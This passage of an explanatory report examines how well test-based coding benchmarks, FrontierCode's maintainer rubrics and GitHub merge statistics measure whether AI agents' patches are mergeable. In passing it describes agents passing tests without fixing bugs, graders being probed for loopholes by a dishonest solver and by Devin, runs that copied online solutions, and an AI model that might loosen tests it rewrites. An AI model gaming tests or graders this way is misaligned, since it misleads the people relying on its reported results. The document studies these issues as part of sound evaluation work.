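The normalised gap remains after accounting for uncertainty in the baseline, but the estimate is less precise. The baseline's standard error of 7 points translates into about 3.3 points on the gap. Combined with the published standard error of 2.7, this gives a standard error of about 4.3 and an interval from roughly 16 to 33 points. That interval may still be too narrow, because the researchers' calculation treats every patch as independent, although several patches often address the same issue and only four people reviewed them.

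The raw gap falls from 34.9 to 23.8 points under a more lenient standard, which counts a patch as a success if the maintainer thinks it is more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. So about a third of the raw gap seems to come from patches that were nearly good enough. Converting the results into time horizons makes the difference look larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments.

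The agents had only one attempt, and would presumably have had more patches accepted if they could have read the review comments and tried again. Evidence from real projects supports this, although it comes from different tasks. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that about 84% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code were eventually merged. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), nearly half of the merged Claude Code pull requests had needed human revision first. Peralta and colleagues found that, for agents in general, a smaller share of the merged pull requests (15.4%) had needed feedback or edits from a reviewer.

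The 24-point gap is therefore an estimate of how far test scores overstate what agents from 2024 and 2025 could do in one attempt with generic instructions. METR says it is not claiming that these agents were incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch. The first was a core functionality failure, which means the patch doesn't properly solve the issue or has bugs. The second was that the patch breaks other code in the project. The third and mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or a failure to follow the project's conventions.

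Test-passing changes with core functionality failures are false positives by the automated grader, and they fit the evidence from Wang and colleagues and from SWE-ABS. But even perfect tests wouldn't catch most code quality problems.

The mix of reasons changed from one AI model to the next:

- The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51. Maintainers accepted many more patches from the newer AI model, but they also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem.
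- Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 tasks, yet maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches than they had from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its progress was mainly in patches that would previously have failed the tests and now had only quality problems.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 tasks, just three more than Claude Opus 4. The main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.
- GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, but its code quality was much worse than that of the Anthropic models.

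An automated grader would score the last three AI models so closely that sampling error alone could easily change their order. Yet maintainers saw clear differences in quality between them, so we can't estimate merge rates by subtracting the same amount from every model's test score.

Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that rejections over code quality depend partly on the maintainer's opinion. He also noted that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. The golden baseline supports his point about opinion, because maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. But the same maintainers rejected about 60% of the agents' passing patches. Differences in taste could account for the extra rejections only if maintainers consistently liked the agents' style less, and an unpopular style is a real defect in a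 project that wants consistent code. Taste also can't explain the rejection of patches that failed to fix the bug.

### Differences between projects

The gap appeared in all three projects, but its size varied widely. The table gives the researchers' estimates for each project and for several alternative analyses of the data. In the last column, a positive number means the test pass rate rose faster than the maintainer merge rate.

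| Analysis | Gap in percentage points (standard error) | Difference in yearly improvement, in points per year (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five AI models, normalised | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five AI models, raw | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| More than 80% progress counts as success, raw | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) |
| State-of-the-art AI models only, normalised | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
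| scikit-learn only, normalised | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, normalised | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, normalised | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn. The difference is about 25 points, with a standard error of about 7, so chance in the selection of patches is unlikely to explain it. But pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, so a large gap could reflect the project's high standards or just the reviewer's.

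This also limits how far the average applies to other projects. The researchers showed that the agents' test pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to their rates on all 500, so the sample doesn't seem unusually hard or easy. But that comparison doesn't measure how strict the maintainers of the other nine projects are. Those projects include Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks.

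The maintainers reviewed the same issue several times, with patches from different AI models, and this may also have affected their decisions. They might have become stricter as they got to know the problem, or more lenient as they tired of it. To check, the researchers arranged the reviews in waves, with no issue appearing twice in the same wave, and tested whether acceptance changed from wave to wave. After adjusting for differences between issues and between AI models, acceptance rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7. This is not evidence of an order effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a shift of several points per wave.

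### Did the gap widen over time?

For forecasting, the change in the gap between test pass rates and merge rates matters more than its size at one time. The researchers fitted one straight line to AI models' test pass rates by release date and another to their normalised merge rates. The test pass rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the normalised merge rate.

The raw difference was 15.5 points a year. Calculating the slopes from these two numbers in the same way as the averages above shows that the test pass rate rose by about 28 points a year, while the merge rate rose by about 12.5 points before normalisation and 18 after it. If those slopes were accurate and continued, test scores would become a steadily worse guide to mergeability until the scores approached 100%.

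METR rightly calls this only weak evidence. The estimate of 9.6 points a year has a standard error of 5.5, so its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 21. If the two rates had improved at the same speed, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The raw difference looks more secure because it is more than three times its standard error, but it compares merge rates that can rise only to about 68% with test pass rates that can rise to 100%. That lower ceiling may account for some of the difference in slope.

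The result also depends heavily on GPT-5, which was not state of the art on this benchmark when it came out. Without GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be widening or closing rapidly. GPT-5 has this much influence because it came late in the period and passed many tests but had poor code quality, so including it lowers the end of the trend line for merge rates.

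The results also differ between projects. For Sphinx and pytest, the test pass rate rose faster than the merge rate, by more than 20 points a year. For scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster by 12.1 points a year, although with a standard error of 10.0 this could be chance. These standard errors indicate how much the slopes might change with different patches from the same five AI models. They don't account for the choice of models, and a different five could have produced a different trend. Whether merge rates rose at all during 2025 is also disputed.

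According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Becker, a co-author of the study, argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a twofold to tenfold gap closes quickly. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take about 3.3 doublings, or 10 to 20 months, to close. This assumes that the ability to write mergeable code grows as fast as the capabilities he had in mind, but his study's data are too noisy to establish that.

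### What about newer AI models?

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* discussed the results and pointed out that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any later model. There still seem to be no blinded maintainer reviews of code changes by later models.

Test scores have since risen. Claude Opus 5 passes 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, so its merge rate would depend almost entirely on how many of its passing patches maintainers accept. Its raw merge rate would be 38% if they accepted the same share as in the study, about 39%, and 66% if they accepted its patches as often as golden ones. Code quality improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a reason to expect more than 38%, but a single comparison between two models is weak evidence for a forecast.

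More recent research has used substitutes for human review. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) looks at unneeded edits in passing patches from newer AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but it measures them automatically, and unneeded edits are only one of the things maintainers object to. FrontierCode is probably the nearest successor to the maintainer study. Lu and colleagues worked on it with the maintainers of 36 projects, each of whom spent more than 40 hours per task.

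## Can a rubric stand in for the maintainer?

METR's four maintainers reviewed about 300 AI-written patches in the whole study. FrontierCode has to grade 750 patches for each setting of each AI model, because it has 150 tasks and the model attempts each one five times. No maintainer would read that many, so Cognition had maintainers write down in advance what they would check. The benchmark can measure mergeability only as well as maintainers can anticipate their reasons for rejecting patches they haven't seen.

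### What goes into a rubric

Lu and colleagues give the agent the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, and a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent has to work out from the code what else the maintainer wants.

The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and decides whether it is a blocker, meaning that a patch that fails it cannot be merged. Blockers include correct behaviour and can also include limits on which files the agent may change or how slow the new code may be. Non-blockers cover qualities that a maintainer wants but might not insist on, such as readability.

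The grading software can check a criterion in six ways. The table's last column shows how each could apply to the rescaling function that crashes on a column of 7s.

| Method | How it works | Possible use for the rescaling bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tests | The software adds tests to the project and runs them | Rescale a column of 7s and expect zeros |
| Commands | It runs the project's build, formatting and style checks | Fail a patch that breaks the formatting rules |
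| Agent's tests on the old code | It runs the agent's new tests on the unrepaired code and expects them to fail | Confirm that the agent's test catches the original crash |
| Scope limits | It checks which files changed, how many lines changed and where | Fail a patch that also reformats the rest of the file |
| Adapted tests | An AI model edits the tests, or the code around them, to fit the agent's choice of names and wording, and then the tests run | Accept a correct helper function with an unexpected name |
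| AI review | An AI model scores the patch against a written instruction, and the patch needs to reach a threshold | Check that the agent reused the existing function for safe division |

Adapted tests would solve the naming problem in SWE-bench Verified's get_annotation task, but an AI model that rewrites a test might loosen it. Running the agent's tests on the old code catches tests that would pass whatever the agent did. It can still miss a useless test, because a test that calls a function only the patch creates will fail on the old code even if it checks nothing useful.

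Swyx, a member of the FrontierCode team, estimated on Hacker News that an AI model grades about 60% of the roughly 3,000 criteria. He added that a maintainer had validated every criterion.

Cognition also had each author test their own rubric. The author played a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to get a passing score with a wrong solution, and Cognition's agent Devin looked for more loopholes. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the original, and if it failed, the rubric was too rigid. Finally, the author wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out between 0 and 100%.

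### Correct behaviour, zero points

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. Its code prints warnings in many places, and the maintainer wants one new function, LOG_WARNING, to print them all. The function should add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The agent has to write the function, find every existing warning and change it to use the function.

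Some warnings run to several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used LOG_WARNING for the first line and printed the rest to standard error with the old command, std::cerr. This may have been to avoid repeating the "warning:" prefix, which LOG_WARNING prints on every call. The rubric requires the whole message to be passed to a single LOG_WARNING call.

Users would see the same text either way, so no test of the program's output could distinguish the two versions. But if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a log file, the first line of each warning would go to the file while the rest would still appear on the screen. This criterion is a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

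The criterion seems fair, because the task required all warnings to go through the new function. But the zero is harsher than a real review, because the patch gets the same score as one that doesn't compile, while a reviewer would normally allow a second attempt. Averaging five attempts doesn't help much when the AI model makes the same choice nearly every time.

### Pass rate and score

FrontierCode's pass rate is the share of attempts that clear every blocker. It is stricter than a test pass rate because blockers can include scope and design. FrontierCode's score also counts non-blockers. A patch that clears every blocker scores the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the maximum possible weight, and any other patch scores zero.

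Suppose an agent clears every blocker in 40 of 100 attempts, and those 40 patches earn 85% of the available weight on average. The pass rate is 40% and the score is 0.40 × 85% = 34%. The score can never be higher than the pass rate, so a score of 34% means that *at least* 34% of the patches met every requirement the maintainers considered essential. The headline figures from Cognition and the figures in Epoch AI's chart are scores, so anyone who reads them as merge rates will underestimate how many patches pass the rubrics.

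Most AI models have several effort settings, which control how much they reason. Cognition averages the five attempts at each setting and reports the setting with the best average. Swyx called this "pass@5", a term that usually means success in at least one of five attempts, but both the launch post and Epoch AI describe an average.

Picking the best setting biases scores upwards, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose an AI model's true average is 10% at every setting, and random variation between runs typically moves each measured average by 2 percentage points. The best of two settings would then average about 11%, and the best of five more than 12%, so AI models with more settings gain an advantage. One commenter in streamer45's thread noticed that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.2% at low effort and 5.9% at medium, which looks more like noise than a benefit of thinking less. Asked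 about this bias, Swyx said he had checked the data and found no meaningful effect on the rankings, but he gave no figures.

The best setting can also be expensive. GPT-5.5 used up to four times fewer tokens (the units of text that AI models read and write) than Claude Opus 4.8. Cognition also plots scores against cost, which is a fairer comparison for anyone with a budget.

### The launch results

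In June 2026, Cognition published results for three sets of tasks. Diamond contains the 50 hardest tasks, Main contains the 100 hardest, and Extended contains all 150.

| AI model | Diamond | Main | Extended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7% | | |
| Kimi K2.6 (best open-source AI model) | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

Because the sets overlap, these figures understate how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task counts equally and each AI model did best at the same effort setting on every set, we can calculate a score for each separate group of 50 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest group, 2 × 34.3 − 13.4 = 55% on the middle group and 3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3 = 87% on the easiest. The same calculation for Kimi K2.6 gives 4%, 28% and 79%. So news reports that the best AI model scored only 13% were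 describing the hardest third of the benchmark, while the easiest third was already close to saturated.

The results had no error bars. When a commenter asked why, swyx answered that reasonable confidence intervals would take 50 or more runs, and that each of the 50 Diamond tasks has 20–40 criteria. But more runs or criteria would not make the 50 tasks more representative. All the criteria for a task apply to the same patch, and a single blocker can override the others.

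We can still put a limit on the error, because partial scores vary no more than passes and failures with the same average. For Claude Opus 4.8 on Diamond, the standard error from the choice of tasks is at most

√(0.134 × 0.866 / 50) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. Its lead of 7.1 points over GPT-5.5 might therefore not survive a different choice of hard tasks. The 18-point lead over Kimi K2.6 on Main is much safer.

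### Would maintainers agree with the scores?

The launch post's main evidence that FrontierCode grades accurately is a comparison with SWE-bench Pro, but the post describes the result in two ways. In one place, it says FrontierCode has an 81% lower *false positive* rate than SWE-bench Pro. In another, it says FrontierCode makes 81% fewer *misclassification errors*, which also include false negatives, than "other leading benchmarks".

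These claims can imply very different numbers of errors. Suppose SWE-bench Pro misjudged 30 of 100 patches, wrongly accepting 10 and wrongly rejecting 20. Cutting only the wrong acceptances by 81% would leave about 22 errors, while cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 6.

Even the stronger claim wouldn't show that the scores measure mergeability, because the post defines both kinds of error in terms of correct and incorrect solutions, and maintainers look for more than correct code. Lu and colleagues go further and claim that a pull request that satisfies the criteria would be approved. One could test this by showing maintainers new patches without their scores, mixed with human-written ones as in METR's study, and comparing their decisions with the rubric's results. The launch post reports no such test. The attempts to break the rubrics are useful, but the person who writes each rubric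 also decides whether its result is right. A second maintainer from the same project might disagree.

FrontierCode may also be stricter than the projects themselves. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the project's own pull request in 60% of tasks in version 1.0 and 80% in version 2.0. Some would differ anyway, because maintainers built some tasks from chains of pull requests or from informal requests. But Cognition's audits also frequently found cases that the projects' own code had missed. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the code the project was using, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

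If many patches that projects merged would fail the blockers, an ordinary human contributor might score close to 50%. Cognition could check this by grading the merged patches with its rubrics, which would give FrontierCode its own golden baseline.

Outsiders can't check much of this because the tasks are private. Cognition wrote in the launch post that it has no current plans to release them because it wants to avoid contamination, although swyx answered "yep" when someone asked whether they would become public. Outsiders also can't audit the tasks the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro.

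Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells coding agents and trains its own AI models. One commenter took the very low launch score of Cognition's SWE-1.6 as a sign of honesty, and the score does suggest that the company didn't design the benchmark to make its existing product look good. But Cognition could still have learned from the benchmark when it built its next product.

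No outside group seems to have repeated the measurements. Epoch AI takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, checked Claude Opus 5.5's score against the leaderboard's data file, so the agreement between these sources shows only that they copied the numbers correctly.

### Why the versions don't make one trend

Cognition has revised FrontierCode twice. Version 1.1 kept Main and Extended, and gives a run zero if the agent consulted an online source containing the solution. Version 2.0, released on October 27, 2026, draws its tasks from 55% more projects and includes security fixes and performance work. Its tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

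Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the task description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should find and fix both. In the rescaling example, a thorough agent might notice that a related function divides by the standard deviation, which is also zero for a column of 7s. Some maintainers would insist on fixing that too. Others would merge the first fix and open a new issue for the second, or even object that a patch with both fixes did more than they had asked for. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide in advance whether to require the second fix.

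Cognition scored eight AI models on both versions, each at its best effort setting:

| AI model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall (percentage points) | Share of score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 80% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 60% |
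| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 44% |

No fixed conversion fits these results. Subtracting 9 points works for Claude Opus 5.5 but would overestimate Kimi K3's new score by more than 17 points. Multiplying by 0.83 would overestimate Kimi K3's score by about 19 points.

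Part of the reason may be that version 2.0 has 43% more blockers. Suppose one agent clears each blocker 95% of the time and another 85% of the time, and that the blockers are independent. With seven blockers per task, the agents would pass 0.95⁷ = 70% and 0.85⁷ = 32% of the tasks. With ten, they would pass 60% and 20%. The stronger agent would keep 86% of its pass rate and the weaker one only 61%, even though each clears individual blockers at the same rate as before.

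SWE-2 also fell from third place to sixth. It scored 50.0% on version 1.1 and 23.9% on version 2.0, where a straight line between the results for Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra would put it at about 35%. The 11-point gap could mean that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the kind of task in version 1.1, or that SWE-2 is worse at large changes, and part of the gap could be chance.

Combining scores from different versions can even reverse a trend. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the original Main set in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 53.4% on version 1.1 in July, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on version 2.0 in October. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than Claude Opus 5, but a single chart of these three scores would show a large rise followed by a decline. The size of the rise is also uncertain. The rule about online solutions would tend to lower scores, but LLM Reference notes that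 the version 1.1 figures come from a field called "new_score", so Cognition may have changed the formula as well.

Results can sometimes be compared across versions of a benchmark. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes an update to another coding benchmark that kept the same tasks, removed unreliable tests and graded the agents' code in a clean environment. Pass rates and the ranking of the AI models stayed close to those of the first version, so a forecaster could, with caution, use results from both.

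Forecasts need to name a version for the same reason. In June, swyx predicted that scores on FrontierCode Main would pass 80% in less than a year. A score of 80% on the original tasks would be a much smaller achievement than 80% on version 2.0.

### Older and newer AI models on one version

The best evidence of a trend comes from running older and newer AI models on the same tasks with the same rubrics. In Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), Swyx's newsletter describes a huge acceleration towards December 2025 on the easiest tier of the original benchmark. On Hacker News he was more guarded, writing that the pattern is visible "if you squint". Harder tiers are less likely to show it. The best AI model of June 2026 scored only 13.4% on Diamond, so earlier models were probably too close to zero for any progress to show. The series of models tested also has gaps, and one commenter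 was disappointed that it left out Claude Opus 4.6.

Results on version 1.1 provide little information about progress since then. LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in October, both at medium effort. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Both models attempted the same tasks, which should make the comparison more precise, but the 1.2-point rise is still compatible with no progress or with a gain of several points.

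Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on version 2.0 in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, at 49.1%. That is 3.6 points above the score Cognition published for Claude Opus 5.5 two weeks earlier. Fable and Opus are separate AI model lines that Anthropic sells side by side, so the difference doesn't measure the rate of improvement over those two weeks.

A longer series on version 2.0 would require testing AI models from 2025, and the harness would complicate the comparison. At launch, Cognition ran AI models in their own companies' harnesses, such as Claude Code for Claude and Codex for GPT, and these harnesses keep changing. An AI model from 2025 in a 2026 harness might do better than any agent that developers could have used in 2025, which would make progress since then look slower than it was.

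## How often are agents' pull requests merged on GitHub?

Most published figures for the share of agents' pull requests merged on GitHub come from the AIDev dataset. Its full 2025 release covers about 930,000 pull requests by five agents, but researchers usually work with a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark).

### How AIDev finds agents' pull requests

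GitHub doesn't record whether a person or an agent wrote a patch, so the dataset's creators searched for traces that each agent tends to leave. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the searches. Several use the name of the branch, the separate line of edits that a contributor wants to merge.

| Agent | Trace | Earliest date searched |
| --- | --- | --- |
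| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starts with "codex/" | May 16, 2025 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account opened the request | December 24, 2024 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starts with "copilot/" and the author is Copilot's account | January 1, 2025 |
| Cursor | Branch name starts with "cursor/" | January 1, 2025 |
| Claude Code | The request contains "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | February 24, 2025 |

These searches miss pull requests if the developer renames the Codex branch or deletes the line about Claude. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that developers also submit agents' code under their own accounts, so AIDev's comparison set of "human" requests may include some agent-written code. The labels are most reliable for Copilot and Devin, which open requests from dedicated bot accounts (*AgenTag*, 2026) and so can be identified regardless of the text.

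A trace also doesn't prove that the agent wrote the whole patch. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a person had made some in 22% and all in 6%, and the history of the other 5% was unclear.

### Merge shares by agent and task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports outcome counts for the 33,596 pull requests, which date from December 2024 to July 2025. The last three columns give the share merged for particular types of task.

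| Agent | Requests | Merged | Merge share | Documentation | Bug fixes | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 18,004 | 82.6% | 92% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,005 | 65.2% | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 271 | 59.0% | 75% | 57% | only 3 requests |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,595 | 53.8% | 71% | 43% | 35% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 2,139 | 43.0% | 61% | 42% | 27% |
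| All five | 33,596 | 24,014 | 71.5% | 84% | 64% | 55% |

For comparison, 76% of the 4,027 human pull requests that Kraishan (2026) sampled in *Not All Agents Are Equal* had been merged. The sample came from projects that also received agents' pull requests.

Every agent had its documentation pull requests merged more often than its bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bug fixes, so an agent that mostly edits documentation could have a high merge share on GitHub without being good at the benchmark's tasks.

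### How the mix of agents changes the total

Codex made 65% of the requests and 75% of the merges. Without it, the merge share is

(24,014 − 18,004) / (33,596 − 21,799) = 6,010 / 11,797 = 51%.

The overall merge share therefore depends heavily on Codex's share of requests. Suppose Codex made 20% of the requests instead of 65%, and every agent kept its own merge share. The overall merge share would be 0.20 × 82.6% + 0.80 × 50.9% = 57%. If developers then switched to Codex until it made 65% of the requests, the overall share would rise to 71.5%, an increase of more than 14 percentage points, although no agent had improved.

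Something like this probably happened in 2025. Codex came out on May 16, so all of its pull requests fall in the last eleven weeks of the dataset. A monthly chart of all agents combined would probably show a jump in late May, and a forecaster could mistake that jump for a sudden advance in AI.

The mix of agents also accounts for part of the 20-point gap between documentation and bug fixes in the bottom row. Codex made about 66% of the documentation requests but 54% of the bug fixes. Among Codex's requests alone, the gap is 10 points.

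Plotting each agent separately removes the first of these problems, but an agent's users and tasks can still change from month to month. The AI model behind the agent can also change, and AIDev's traces identify only the agent, not the model.

### Requests that are still open

An unmerged request may still be waiting for a decision. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, divided the same 33,596 requests into 71.5% merged, 21.6% closed without merging and 6.9% still open. The merge share among requests with a decision is therefore 71.5 / (71.5 + 21.6) = 77%.

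Both figures are valid, but studies that use different ones aren't comparable. Counting open requests as failures lowers the merge rate when decisions are slow, especially near the end of the dataset. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, the last recorded merge or closure came less than four hours after the last request was opened, so a request from the final day could count as merged only if somebody merged it very quickly.

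This affects some agents more than others. Nachuma and Zibran found that the median time to a decision was under an hour for Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot, which also had an unusually large share of open requests. Leaving out open requests overstates the merge rate if people merge good patches quickly and let poor ones sit for months. The fairest method is to give every request the same amount of time, such as 90 days, and count how many were merged by then.

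### Why the share can exceed the maintainer merge rate

The 71.5% merge rate is about three times the raw rate of roughly 23% in METR's blinded review. The two figures cover different AI models and projects, and they also differ in how pull requests came to be counted.

People choose which tasks to give an agent, presumably avoiding those they expect it to fail, and they can discard bad drafts. According to Rahman and colleagues, Codex users review the result before opening a pull request. If a user asks Codex for ten patches, submits six and merges five, the merge share is 83%, although only half of the agent's attempts succeeded. Copilot and Devin open requests from their own accounts, so more of their failed attempts may be visible, which could explain part of Codex's lead.

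People can also repair a patch before merging it, as *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found for Claude Code.

The person who approves the patch is often the person who asked for it. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology, examined 25,264 pull requests that Codex, Copilot and Claude Code opened between May and July 2025. A single person both reviewed and edited the agent's work in 78.9% of them. (The count given for this group, 19,488, is 77.1% of the total.) In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work and nobody edited it.

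It is safer to say that one person handled most of the requests than that one person reviewed them. In the AIDev subset, only 24% of agents' requests received a formal review, so many of Raida's reviewers probably did little more than merge or close the request. It is also unclear how much they edited, because Codex and Claude Code work through the developer's account and the study may have attributed some of the agents' edits to the developer.

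The speed of the decisions also suggests light review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 57.7% of the merged requests were merged within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

Human contributors merge their own work too, but less often. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compares who reviewed the merged requests in each project, then averages across projects:

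| Who reviewed the request | Agents' requests | Human requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who opened it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Somebody other than the author took part in about a quarter of agents' requests and nearly half of human ones.

Agents' pull requests were merged about as often with one person involved (81.2%) as with several (80.3%), Raida told Help Net Security in *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. The similar shares don't establish that independent review makes no difference, because single reviewers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled fixes.

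The share of requests merged on GitHub understates the quality of the code, because some requests are rejected for other reasons. Ehsani and colleagues studied 600 rejected requests, sampled from all five agents. They found that 38% were closed without meaningful human involvement and 23% duplicated other work. They attributed only 22% of the rejections to the code itself, mostly because it failed automated tests. A few requests were never meant to be merged and had titles such as "testing DO NOT MERGE".

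### Separating the agent from the project

An agent can have a high merge share simply because people use it in projects that merge nearly everything they receive. Suppose project A merges 95% of requests and project B merges 40%, whichever agent wrote them. If Codex sends 90 requests to A and 10 to B, its merge share is 89.5%. If Devin sends 10 to A and 90 to B, its share is 45.5%, although the two agents are equally good.

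Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, published in July, tried to remove this effect with a mixed-effects regression. They used requests to Python projects up to November 2025 and left out those still open. The regression assumes that

log-odds of a merge = baseline + agent effect + quarter effect + project effect.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a merge. Each project has its own adjustment to the log-odds, which is positive if the project merges requests more often than average. The regression assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve, so a project with only two or three requests gets an adjustment close to zero unless its results are extreme. The agent effects describe how the agents would compare in a typical project.

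The adjustment makes a large difference. The raw shares below come from the researchers' counts for 309 projects with at least two agent requests.

| Agent | Raw merge share | Estimate for a typical project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 70.3% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 37.7% | 43.0% |

Codex drops by 17 points, which suggests that many of its pull requests went to projects that merge almost everything. Claude Code moves into first place, but its lead over Codex isn't statistically significant.

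The regression can't fully separate the effect of the agent from that of the project, because few projects used more than one agent. The agents' project counts add up to 348, which is 39 more than the number of distinct projects, so at most 39 projects had two or more requests from each of more than one agent. The regression therefore still mostly compares agents working on different projects. It also doesn't adjust for the type of task or for drafts that people discarded.

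Other evidence also suggests that acceptance depends on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects that had merged a larger share of agents' other pull requests were more likely to accept their performance fixes, with acceptance rising from 33% to 84%. The content of the fix was much less closely related to acceptance.

### What the quarterly trend measures

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and estimated the probability of a merge in each. The estimates were, in order, 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%. The length and dates of these periods vary by project. Each period lasts almost three months in a project that used agents from January to November, but three and a half days in one that used them for two weeks in June.

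The results therefore address whether projects merge more of agents' pull requests as the projects gain experience with agents. They can't show whether agents improved during 2025, because each quarter combines pull requests from many different months.

None of the differences between quarters is statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement. For the largest change, from the second quarter to the third, the published standard error gives a 95% interval from about −1 to +9 percentage points.

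The researchers also combined all projects and divided each agent's whole period of use into four parts, which is closer to a trend over calendar time. The share of pull requests merged tended to rise for Claude Code and Copilot and fall for Codex and Cursor, with no consistent trend for Devin. This analysis doesn't adjust for differences between projects, so the changes could reflect shifts in which projects people used each agent on.

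### Does merged code last?

If people merge agents' patches too easily, the problems should appear later. One sign would be a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. Kraishan looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge:

| Author | Merged requests followed by a revert |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Humans | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
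| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from humans, but the measure is crude. Kraishan checked the file that each request had changed most and looked for later edits whose descriptions resembled reverts. This method would count edits that undid someone else's work in the same file and miss rewrites of the agent's code that weren't described as reverts. Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts as a main outcome, partly because projects also undo changes when they redesign something.

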